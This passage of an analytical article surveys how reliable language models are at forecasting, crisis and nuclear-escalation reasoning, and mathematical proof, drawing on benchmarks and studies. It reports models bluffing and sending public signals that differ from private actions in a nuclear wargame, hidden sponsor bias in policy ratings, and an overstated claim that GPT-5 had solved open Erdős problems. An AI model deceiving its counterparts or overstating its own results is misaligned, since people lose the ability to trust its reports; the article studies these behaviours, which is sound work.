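Forecasts were most accurate on geopolitics, which isn't what Good Judgment would lead one to expect. But the gap between geopolitics and technology amounts to four questions. Also, 67% of the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus's spring tournament resolved to no, so a forecaster can often be right by predicting that nothing dramatic will happen.

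The Brier scores of another model in the experiment, GPT-4.1, need even more caution. It answered 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly, yet its Brier score was 0.40. That score is impossible if its probabilities matched its answers, meaning it gave at least 50% to whichever outcome it chose. Each correct answer would then score at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the average could not exceed 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. GPT-4.1 may sometimes have reported its confidence in a "no", which the scoring then treated as the probability of a "yes".

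More information didn't always help. Without news, a model correctly predicted that American tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June, citing precedent and political friction. It changed its forecast after reading headlines describing such a rise as likely, even though they reported only a possibility and the question required the policy to be in force by the deadline.

### Can any of them beat the market?

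A forecaster who has seen the market's price deserves credit only for improving on it. In August 2026, Dominus tested whether 527 ForecastBench entrants had done so, and 442 of them did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for having run 527 tests, some of which would look significant by luck. Without that correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) did significantly better. Dominus argues that it is fair to omit the correction for those two because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

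Dominus's summary that entrants did worse than the price they were shown is slightly too harsh. The test compares forecasts with the market price on the day they were due, but the price in the prompt was ten days older. The newer price is more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084), so some entrants did worse than a price that reflected information ForecastBench hadn't given them. On the published leaderboard, 69 of the 273 entries beat the older price, though Dominus gives no significance test for that count. Entrants often had little room to improve on the price, because half of the market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%.

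Dominus also compares how ForecastBench's own simple models do on the same questions with and without the market price, which is closer to the situation of somebody asking a chatbot about a war. Without the price, their median Brier Index was 51.5, barely above the 50 for always answering 50%. With it, they reached 68.1, while copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Nearly all of their apparent skill on these questions therefore came from the price, and the chip question might not have a market at all.

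Without access to market prices, a system that can search forecasts much better than one that can't. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built by the investment firm Bridgewater. On ForecastBench's market questions it scored 0.085 without seeing prices, while the prices themselves scored 0.096 (lower is better). On a harder set of 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets on politics, economics and technology, the market scored 0.111 and the system 0.126. A weighted average of the two, with about two thirds of the weight on the market, scored 0.106 and beat both, so the system's forecasts evidently contained information that the market prices lacked, even though they were less accurate on this set.

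Trading results are another kind of evidence. The startup FutureSearch bets on Kalshi, a prediction market, when its AI disagrees with the market's prices. The Hindustan Times reports that it has gained 6% since June on $100,000. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but that was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it isn't representative of what AI-assisted traders earn.

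### How the leading systems arrive at a number

A typical chatbot writes one argument and attaches one number to it. The leading forecasting systems produce many arguments and then process the numbers.

Cassi's system breaks a question into sub-questions and search queries, retrieves recent material and filters it for relevance. Several different models then make forecasts, and another model analyzes their reasoning to produce the final forecast. AIA Forecaster works similarly, and Alur and colleagues measured what its stages contribute. Ten copies of a model research the question independently, each choosing its next search based on what it has just read. A supervisor model looks for disagreements among the ten, such as two different base rates, and runs searches to settle them. If it is highly confident in its revised forecast, that forecast replaces the average of the ten. Finally, a formula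 adjusts the probability.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
| With the supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Complete system, with the final adjustment | 0.1076 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.1110 |

Averaging helps for a mathematical reason. For M forecasts $p_i$ with average $\bar p$, and an outcome y that is 1 or 0,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(p_i-y)^2=(\bar p-y)^2+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

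The left side is the typical score of a single forecast. The right side is the score of the forecasts' average plus their spread around it. A single forecast therefore typically scores worse than the average by exactly the spread, whatever the outcome. In the table the spread is about 0.0042, so single forecasts typically lie about 6.5 percentage points from their average. A user who asks once can't tell whether the forecast is above or below that average.

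The supervisor needed its searches to beat the plain average. When Alur and colleagues had a model only read the ten forecasts and write a final one, it scored 0.1168, worse than the average, and tended to give too much weight to outliers. When they asked it to pick the best of the ten, it could hardly tell which forecast was more accurate, even with all ten arguments in front of it. Its choices scored 0.1191, against 0.1199 for an unselected single forecast.

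The final adjustment, a form of *Platt scaling*, pushes probabilities away from 50%:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=\sqrt{3}\times\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The formula turns 60% into 67%, 80% into 92%, and 90% into 98%. Alur and colleagues use it because they found that models' forecasts are too close to 50%, perhaps 60% for something that should get 85%. If the original forecast is on the wrong side of 50%, the formula makes it worse. The formula also improves superforecasters' medians, but the system still outperformed them in that comparison. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, reports that a similar correction improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016.

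According to the same synthesis, AIA Forecaster's result should not be treated as proof of parity, because the main tests used events that had already happened, and searches can reveal the outcomes. Alur and colleagues estimate that this affected about 1.65% of search results and barely changed the scores. They also ran the system on markets that were still open. On the 64 that soon closed, it scored 0.100 against the market's 0.111, where lower is better. This is encouraging, but the sample is too small to show which is more accurate. Without search, the system scored 0.361, which is worse than giving every event a 50% chance.

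A good record for such a system applies only to the corrected average, not to the individual arguments behind it. Suppose two runs on the chip question argue that country A will fail, one with 90% confidence and the other with 70%. Their average is 80%, which the formula raises to 92%. If the system has a good record, 92% is the number to use, although neither argument supports it. The user of an ordinary chatbot sees only one of the two arguments, with its own uncorrected number, and nobody has tracked how accurate those numbers are.

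Readers wouldn't fix this by applying the formula themselves, because Alur and colleagues chose it for averages of their own system's forecasts. De Neufville also finds that AI forecasters are sometimes too sure of their reasoning, and in those cases the formula would move the forecast in the wrong direction.

A good model answering alone can still forecast much better than the general public. On the questions in the table, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.122 and the public scored 0.145, where lower is better. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that, as of May 2026, well-known models without forecasting software were approaching the Metaculus crowd but remained far below the Pros. The Metaculus synthesis estimates that good forecasting software is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models, so each new generation of models makes up much of the shortfall from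 working without it.

### If this, then that

Nearly all of these results concern simple questions of the form "Will X happen by this date?" The chip argument depends on a different skill, making *conditional forecasts*, because the chain rule uses probabilities such as that of premise 3 if premises 1 and 2 are true.

There is little evidence on conditional forecasts, and it is unfavorable. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested language models on them about a year before he wrote. The models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they couldn't fully handle the concept. His account is second-hand and includes no scores. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought models were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but wouldn't guess whether models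 were better or worse than an average smart person. The institute was working on a new benchmark that should give a better measure within months.

Conditional forecasts can also be accurate and still mislead a decision-maker, who usually wants to know what an action would cause. Suppose A's chance of success depends on whether the export controls last and on whether its own machines are ready:

| | A's machines ready | A's machines not ready |
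|---|---|---|
| Controls lapse | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Controls hold | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Suppose also that governments mostly drop the controls once A can do without foreign machines. A's machines are then ready in, say, 60% of cases where the controls lapse but only 10% of cases where they hold. The conditional forecasts are 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 if the controls lapse and 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15 if they hold, a difference of 39 percentage points.

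Lifting the controls would have a much smaller effect, raising A's chances by 10 points if the machines are ready and by 20 if they aren't. If the controls have a 10% chance of lapsing, the machines are ready in 15% of all cases, and the average effect is 0.15 × 10 + 0.85 × 20 = 18.5 points. A minister who mistook the 39 points for the effect of lifting the controls would overestimate it by a factor of two.

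The remedy, as in the table, is to hold the other important facts fixed, compare, and then average over them. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, which are far too many to ask a human forecaster about, but a model can handle them. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but of no studies of how well it works. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise in the real world, so the institute is starting with a strategy game that researchers can replay with one thing changed.

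Language models' long-range forecasts are hard to assess because too little time has passed. ForecastBench includes questions with horizons of up to ten years, but few of those have resolved. People's forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell what would happen from what wouldn't about as reliably as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the startup Mantic, thinks human judgment still has an edge over periods of years, although capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test.

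The chip question runs to the end of 2030. A model's record on four-month questions is some evidence of how reliable its 2030 forecast is, but nobody knows how much to discount that record. Direct evidence will come too late to help the person asking, because a model must be at least four years old to have a record on four-year forecasts.

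## How well do language models reason about wars and crises?

A head of government in a crisis wants to know how likely a war is to end by June, what each side wants, and what she should do. Language models readily assess each side's aims and recommend actions, but these answers are harder to score than a probability. Researchers have either tracked models' answers over the course of a real war or given them invented crises with no correct answer.

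### Following a war as it happened

On February 28th 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran struck back the same day. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, used the start of the war to test five models whose training had ended before the war began. They picked 11 moments between February 27th and March 6th, such as a halt in Qatar's gas production and the naming of a new supreme leader in Iran. At each moment, they gave the models only news articles published before it. The pool grew from 158 articles to 1,787, and the oldest were dropped once the text reached about 120,000 tokens. The models answered questions by writing an analysis that ended with a probability. Forty-two of the questions could be checked against events. Five broader ones, such as how the war would end, were asked at every moment and were not scored.

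For the 42 questions, the score depends on how far each probability was from the outcome:

$$\text{Score} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}|p_k - y_k|$$

Here $p_k$ is the model's probability for event $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 if the event had happened by the time of writing in mid-March and 0 if it hadn't. Higher scores are better, and a model that gives every event a 50% probability scores 0.50.

| Model | Outbreak of war | Widening of the war | Economic effects | Political signals | Overall |
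|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

The average of 0.72 is clearly better than always answering 50%. Nobody knows how it compares with an informed person, because no human forecaster answered the same questions.

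Unlike the Brier score, this score rewards exaggeration. If an event is 70% likely, a model that gives 70% has an expected score of 1 − (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.58, while one that gives 100% can expect 0.70. GPT-5.4's last place may therefore reflect caution more than poor judgment. On whether Iran would retaliate, for example, it gave 80% where Claude gave 95%. Li and colleagues also warn that such differences in style make the models hard to compare.

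The researchers put more weight on the difference between topics, and consider models more reliable on economic and logistical consequences than on politics with many actors. Some of the economic reasoning was good. Claude pointed out that insurers could effectively close the Strait of Hormuz by canceling their cover, even if ships could still physically pass. GPT-5.4 argued that Asian and European buyers would bid against each other for the remaining gas and that poorer countries would run short first. The worst result was on a political question, whether Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments. The models' average score was 0.18, which means they gave withdrawal a probability of about 82%. Iran had not withdrawn by mid-March.

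But the economic questions were also easier. One was whether gas prices would rise after Qatar stopped producing, and another was whether importers would look for other suppliers. Few people would have answered no to either. The one economic question that depended on several governments acting together, whether international navies would escort merchant ships, had an average score of only 0.34. That fits the researchers' explanation, but a single question can also change a category's average considerably, since there were only nine economic questions and seven on political signals. Without the non-proliferation question, the average for the widening of the war would rise by about four points, closing a third of the gap with the economic average.

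The 42 questions are also far from independent. They all concern the first days of one war, so a model that misjudged Iran's leaders could get many of them wrong. Each model answered each question only once. A "no" sometimes meant "not yet", for instance on whether American ground troops would go in.

### One model, two arguments

On the day before the attack, the models had to estimate how likely the United States was to strike Iran. In a separate question, they had to estimate how likely it was that the United States could put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action. The two outcomes are nearly opposites, yet GPT-5.4 gave 75% to strikes and 60% to diplomacy. These probabilities can be calculated from the models' scores because the outcomes are known. Each of the five models gave the two outcomes a combined probability of between 126% and 140%.

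The word "could" may have led the model to give high numbers, and a government can try diplomacy before it bombs. Even so, given the same news, the model would have offered a user who asked only one of the questions a reasonable case for expecting war or for expecting diplomacy, depending on the question.

A model's argument can also make its forecast seem more accurate than it is. Li and colleagues report that, when asked whether Britain would join the war directly, Gemini gave a lot of weight to opposition politicians who wanted to join. They credit Claude and GPT-5.4 with attending to what the Royal Navy was doing. Britain had not joined by the cutoff, but the scores imply that GPT-5.4 had put the chance at 55%, much closer to Gemini's 65% than to Claude's 18%.

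Over time, the models' forecasts shifted toward a longer war. Before the attack, all five predicted a fairly quick and clean resolution and treated the American build-up mainly as pressure for a deal, although they gave strikes at least a 75% chance. In the first phase, Gemini predicted that the next two to four weeks would be decisive, but by March 6th it forecast another three to six months of hostilities. Claude first put a ceasefire framework two to eight weeks away, and later six to twelve. These forecasts are the researchers' own summaries of long answers, and the milestones differ from one phase to the next, so they can't be used to measure how wrong the early estimates were.

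At least one of the printed answers seems to contain *leakage*, meaning that information about the outcome reached a model that was supposed to be predicting it. Asked whether Iran would retaliate for the strikes of February 28th, Claude gave a probability of 95% and cited Iranian missile strikes on American bases in five countries. It also named the new supreme leader, whose appointment the study's timeline dates to March 3rd. News sites often update a page after publishing it, so a later version may have got into the collection. The other four models answered as if even the American and Israeli strikes had not happened yet. Claude's 95% therefore scored higher than their 80% to 90% partly because news of the retaliation had already reached it.

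A model can also go wrong when it has the right evidence. *GeopoliticalQA* (Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues, 2026) tested six freely downloadable models with questions about 415 reports from think tanks, governments and aid organizations, and gave them the passages needed to answer. Another model, GPT-5.4, graded the answers. Even the best of the six, Llama-3.3-70B, gave flawed answers to 28% of factual questions, 38% of comparisons, 47% of questions that required an inference and 70% of questions about risks. "Flawed" includes minor faults, only about 11 of the 250 test questions concerned risks, and none of the six was a leading commercial model. Still, the rates rise in the order one would expect if drawing conclusions is harder than finding facts, and an assessment of a war consists mostly of conclusions.

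### Crises with no right answer

Researchers can rerun an invented crisis with one detail changed to test whether a model is consistent, and they can compare its choices with people's. But an invented crisis has no real outcome to check the model's advice against, so neither test can show whether the advice is correct.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. Each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from total surrender to nuclear war. Over 21 games totalling 329 turns, the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

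Payne considers that reasoning sophisticated. The models bluffed and reasoned about what their opponent believed and how it would react. But no model ever chose to give way or withdraw, even when it was doing very badly. At most, they reduced the violence. Opponents responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. Every game produced a winner, which may have left the models little reason to compromise.

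Which model looked like the best strategist depended on whether the scenario had a deadline. Claude won all its games against other models when there was no deadline, but only a third when there was one. GPT-5.2 won none of the games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. Each model played only 12 games against the others, so the percentages are rough. Still, testing the models in only one kind of scenario would have led to the wrong choice of model for the other kind.

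Other researchers have compared models with people. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, used four exercises that American universities had run with groups of students. The subjects were the Middle East, tensions over Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. Each group played a government or organization and chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. Three of the exercises had a second round. Six models received the same briefings and menus, and this is how often they picked the same action as the students:

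| Model | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Picking at random from three to six options would match the students' choices 17% to 33% of the time. So the better models were well above chance in the first round, but no model was clearly above chance in the second.

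Models and people may diverge as a crisis develops, but the design of the test could also explain the result. The students announced and discussed the first-round results before choosing again, while each model was prompted to make the decisions for both rounds, and for all the actors, in a single answer, so it had no first-round results to react to. The students may also have chosen badly, so agreeing with them doesn't show that a model was right.

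The models' explanations were more uniform than their choices. About a third of the explanations relied mainly on stability and de-escalation, and all six models favored cooperative language over talk of rivalry and power. Yet every model chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first, which a reader who saw only the explanations could easily have missed. The students' choices also became more severe, so the scenarios probably account for some of the increase.

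### The same question, asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests. It has 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern escalation in a crisis. The rest are about arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons and stopping other countries from acquiring them. Changing the country in the leading role and adding different sentences to the scenarios produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, for about 380,000 responses.

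In the escalation scenarios, the models could avoid escalation, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. The share of answers involving a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. No model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

Models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts. This standard is demanding, because a model that chose its most common option 85% of the time would meet it on only 44% of prompts. More worryingly, a model's five answers to the same escalation prompt included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices 24% of the time, and 42% of the time for DeepSeek.

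Averaging repeated forecasts makes them more accurate, but a user can't average a nuclear threat with a decision not to escalate. The user can only count how often each recommendation appears, which requires asking more than once. Consistent recommendations aren't reassuring by themselves. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, with five matching answers on 72% of prompts, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

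A model's behavior in one kind of scenario poorly predicted its behavior in another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the seven other models. Every model almost always advised against acquiring nuclear weapons.

The multiple-choice format hides some of what the models would otherwise advise. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Models that flatly refused to cooperate in the main test may therefore have preferred conditional cooperation.

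### Does the prompt cause the escalation?

A model's recommendations depended heavily on which country it was advising. When that country was North Korea, 31% of the escalation answers chose a nuclear option, compared with about 10% for the United States in the same scenarios. The difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. In a sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But the benchmark has no correct answers, so it can't show whether the differences reflect sensible adjustment or prejudice.

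Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike had less effect. It significantly raised the rate of nuclear options for three of the eight models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about four each for GPT and GLM.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that users can control escalation with simple changes. They repeated an earlier wargame in which eight imaginary countries, all played by the same model, act over 14 simulated days. Each action earned points, from −2 for a conciliatory step to 60 for nuclear escalation. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to restrain.

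| Change | Average escalation score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.37 |
| A short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 |
| An instruction to weigh goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 |
| Low randomness | 3.33 |
| An instruction to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 |

*Temperature*, the randomness setting, determines how often a model picks something other than the most likely next token. Lowering it almost to zero cut the average score by 48%. The instruction about de-escalation cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature.

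They are right that a high escalation score in one setup isn't a fixed property of a model. But they ran each version only ten times, on one small model, and didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a lower score may or may not reflect better strategy. The result also gives a reason to doubt the model's advice as evidence. If fewer than 50 words in the prompt can more than halve the escalation, a user who asks for restraint and gets it has learned little about whether restraint is wise.

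### The same policy with a different sponsor

A prompt can also steer a model even when it contains no instruction to favor one answer. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, described two deliberately dull international policies to four models: a shared digital platform for customs paperwork and a shared platform for reporting cyberattacks. Only the last sentence of each description varied, naming the United States, the European Union, China or Russia as a supporter. The models rated each combination of policy and supporter ten times, on a scale from 0 to 100.

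GPT-5 gave the policies an average of 80.5 with American support, 78.6 with European support, 66.6 with Chinese support and 63.2 with Russian support. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment but asked for a short explanation along with the score. This table shows by how many points the average rating with American or European support exceeded the average with Chinese or Russian support:

| Model | Score only | Score and explanation |
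|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41 | 22 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 | 20 |

DeepSeek, the one Chinese model, showed no significant difference between supporters when it gave only a score. When it also had to explain the score, its average rating fell by 23 points for policies with Chinese support and by 33 for those with Russian support. Gemini became less harsh when it had to explain. The prompt asked for the score before the explanation. If DeepSeek followed that order, it hadn't yet written the explanation when it gave the score, so the request alone was enough to change its rating.

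Asking a model for its reasons can therefore change its judgment. A user who asked DeepSeek to explain its evaluation, in order to make it more transparent, would have got a different evaluation.

Some sensitivity to the sponsor is reasonable. A country's record matters when other countries would share cyberattack warnings with it, and Claude penalized Chinese and Russian support much more for the cyber policy than for the customs policy. When the models gave explanations, these often included explicit concerns that Chinese or Russian backing could mean surveillance or hidden motives, so readers can evaluate that reason and reject it if they disagree.

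An argument that never mentions the sponsor doesn't give the reader that chance. Suppose a model objects to the customs platform because it would be expensive and hard to connect to existing systems. Both objections apply whoever supports the platform, so a reader could check them, find them sound, and still not notice that the sponsor's identity had lowered the rating by 15 points. The sponsor would be an unreported influence, like the hints Young added to multiple-choice questions.

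The chip argument has the same weakness once country A gets a real name. The model could give the same five premises, word for word, for two countries but report 90% confidence for one and 75% for the other. Part of that difference might be justified, since countries differ in money and engineers, but the user couldn't tell from the premises how much came from the name alone. To find out, the user would have to ask again with the name changed.

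## How reliable are their arguments on technical questions?

Some technical answers are easier to check than others. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, but a claim about a new material has to be tested in a laboratory, and a claim about what engineers will have built by 2030 can't be checked until then. Language models have done best where checking is easiest. In the autumn of 2026 they produced, or helped to produce, proofs for two of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and leading mathematicians think both proofs are probably correct. There is less evidence about their other technical arguments, and it is less favorable.

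### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. An ordinary proof leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in, but a proof in Lean has to account for every one. A small program called the *kernel* accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or from earlier results by one of a fixed set of rules. A proof that passes therefore has no unsupported steps, however long it is.

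Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so somebody has to check that this statement is the real problem. If someone translated the chip conclusion into formal language and defined "in volume" as a billion chips a day, a proof that country A won't manage that could be flawless, but the user would learn nothing from it. A formal statement can also include a condition that nothing satisfies. "Every whole number that is both even and odd is a perfect square" is a theorem because no whole number is both even and odd.

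The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out, shows what a thorough check involves. On November 20th 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later. Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked:

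- Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same raw proof file.
- Two independent tools compared the theorem in his code with Mathlib's statement and found that they were the same.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the raw proof.

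Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the checkers ran on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files couldn't affect the result.

None of this required anyone to understand the argument. Alpöge admitted that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own summary of them might make no sense. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, was still 98% or 99% certain that the proof was correct. By contrast, a reader of the chip argument can follow every sentence but can't confirm most of them.

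### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without limit. On September 8th 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can, along with a Lean version (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*). According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 agents, which are copies of a model that work on a task and message each other, wrote roughly 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the result into Lean.

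Outside experts have been cautiously positive about the proof's correctness. The mathematicians quoted in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that the proof was technically correct, but found its 166 pages very hard to learn from. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the problem, one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), dated September 11th, said that the problem had "apparently been settled". Nearly three months later, its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) still referred to "claims".

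That wording isn't evidence of a mistake, because the institute's process is deliberately slow and its principles require broad acceptance based on understanding as well as correctness. But the Lean community's certificate covers the Riemann proof and not OpenAI's, so the public evidence for OpenAI's proof is somewhat weaker.

Even an argument written for a computer can be incomplete. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a separate Navier–Stokes paper, claiming that a flow can break down without any outside force. The Hindustan Times reports that the proof depended on a numerical certificate they had not yet released.

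### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6th 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. This is a much larger sample than a couple of celebrated proofs, which don't show how often a model's mathematical arguments are right. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

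OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company revised 14 others because of problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

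The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release. The true share with errors is probably higher, since experts had hardly begun reading. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly worried about the results without a Lean proof, which were the majority. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI's own advisory group confirmed the results, but IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group had not endorsed them.

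Even specialists read unformalized proofs slowly. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about attempts at ten research problems in February, that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. The quality of the writing isn't much help in judging correctness either. Some of the October manuscripts may be correct even though Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, according to Infobae, called them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

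A Lean proof also can't show that a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from a list named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the list's website, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.

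The same problem recurred in August 2026, though the mathematics was much better. OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* with proofs formalized in Lean, and said there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. In both episodes, the problem lay in the claims made about the mathematics, and proof checkers don't check those claims.

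### Errors that models can recognize but still make

OpenAI's best results came from huge amounts of computing. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* tested 24 models under more ordinary conditions. It uses a logical notation simple enough to explain in a short prompt, and its problems are abstract, so remembering mathematics helps little. A program ignores small notation mistakes and finds the first real error in each proof.

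Here is how three models from 2025 did on a popular set of mathematics problems, which scores only the final answers, and on one of the simpler proof-writing tasks:

| Model | Correct final answers (MATH 500) | Valid proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |

The scores in the first column are within four points of each other, so they don't show that one model wrote valid proofs nearly three times as often as another. Newer models do better, and by May 2026 the leading ones performed strongly on several of the basic tasks, though the hardest were still far from solved.

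Models often wrote a proof containing a bad inference and then rejected the same inference when given it on its own. Even the best models did this. So the error didn't come from ignorance of the rule, and the same model could find some of the errors in a long argument. A user could check a step of the chip argument by asking about it alone in a new conversation. That would help only with errors of logic, not with a mistaken belief about A's machines.

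The models' stated confidence didn't reliably identify the bad steps. On a task that required filling gaps in a chain of equations, many models were badly calibrated, and overconfidence was a particular problem. Discarding every answer below some confidence level would therefore not have reliably removed the wrong ones. This is worrying for the chip argument because the models were overconfident on small problems with definite answers, where you might expect them to tell most easily whether they were right.

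### Research that a program can't check

Logic alone can't establish most technical claims, because they are about the physical world or the behavior of some system. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that carry out research, mostly in computing, with varying amounts of human help. It reviews the papers on 24 working systems to see what an outsider could verify.

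Twenty of the 24 had released their code. Only nine had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a particular run, and only nine reported any method of checking that a finding was new. A single researcher's classifications are partly a matter of judgment, and in the survey a second reader agreed less often on novelty than on what had been released.

Nine of the systems could run an experiment, read the result and choose the next experiment without a person. In seven, this amounted to mechanical re-runs. For the eighth, the developers claimed success without an outside check. The ninth was externally validated but predates language-model agents.

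Two chemistry projects show how a check can fall short. ChemCrow connects a language model to chemists' tools, and its developers found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it graded its own work. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, made dozens of inorganic compounds, but other scientists later questioned whether it had identified the products correctly. A real-world experiment is a much stronger test than a model's opinion, but someone still has to interpret the measurement.

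### Forecasts of AI progress

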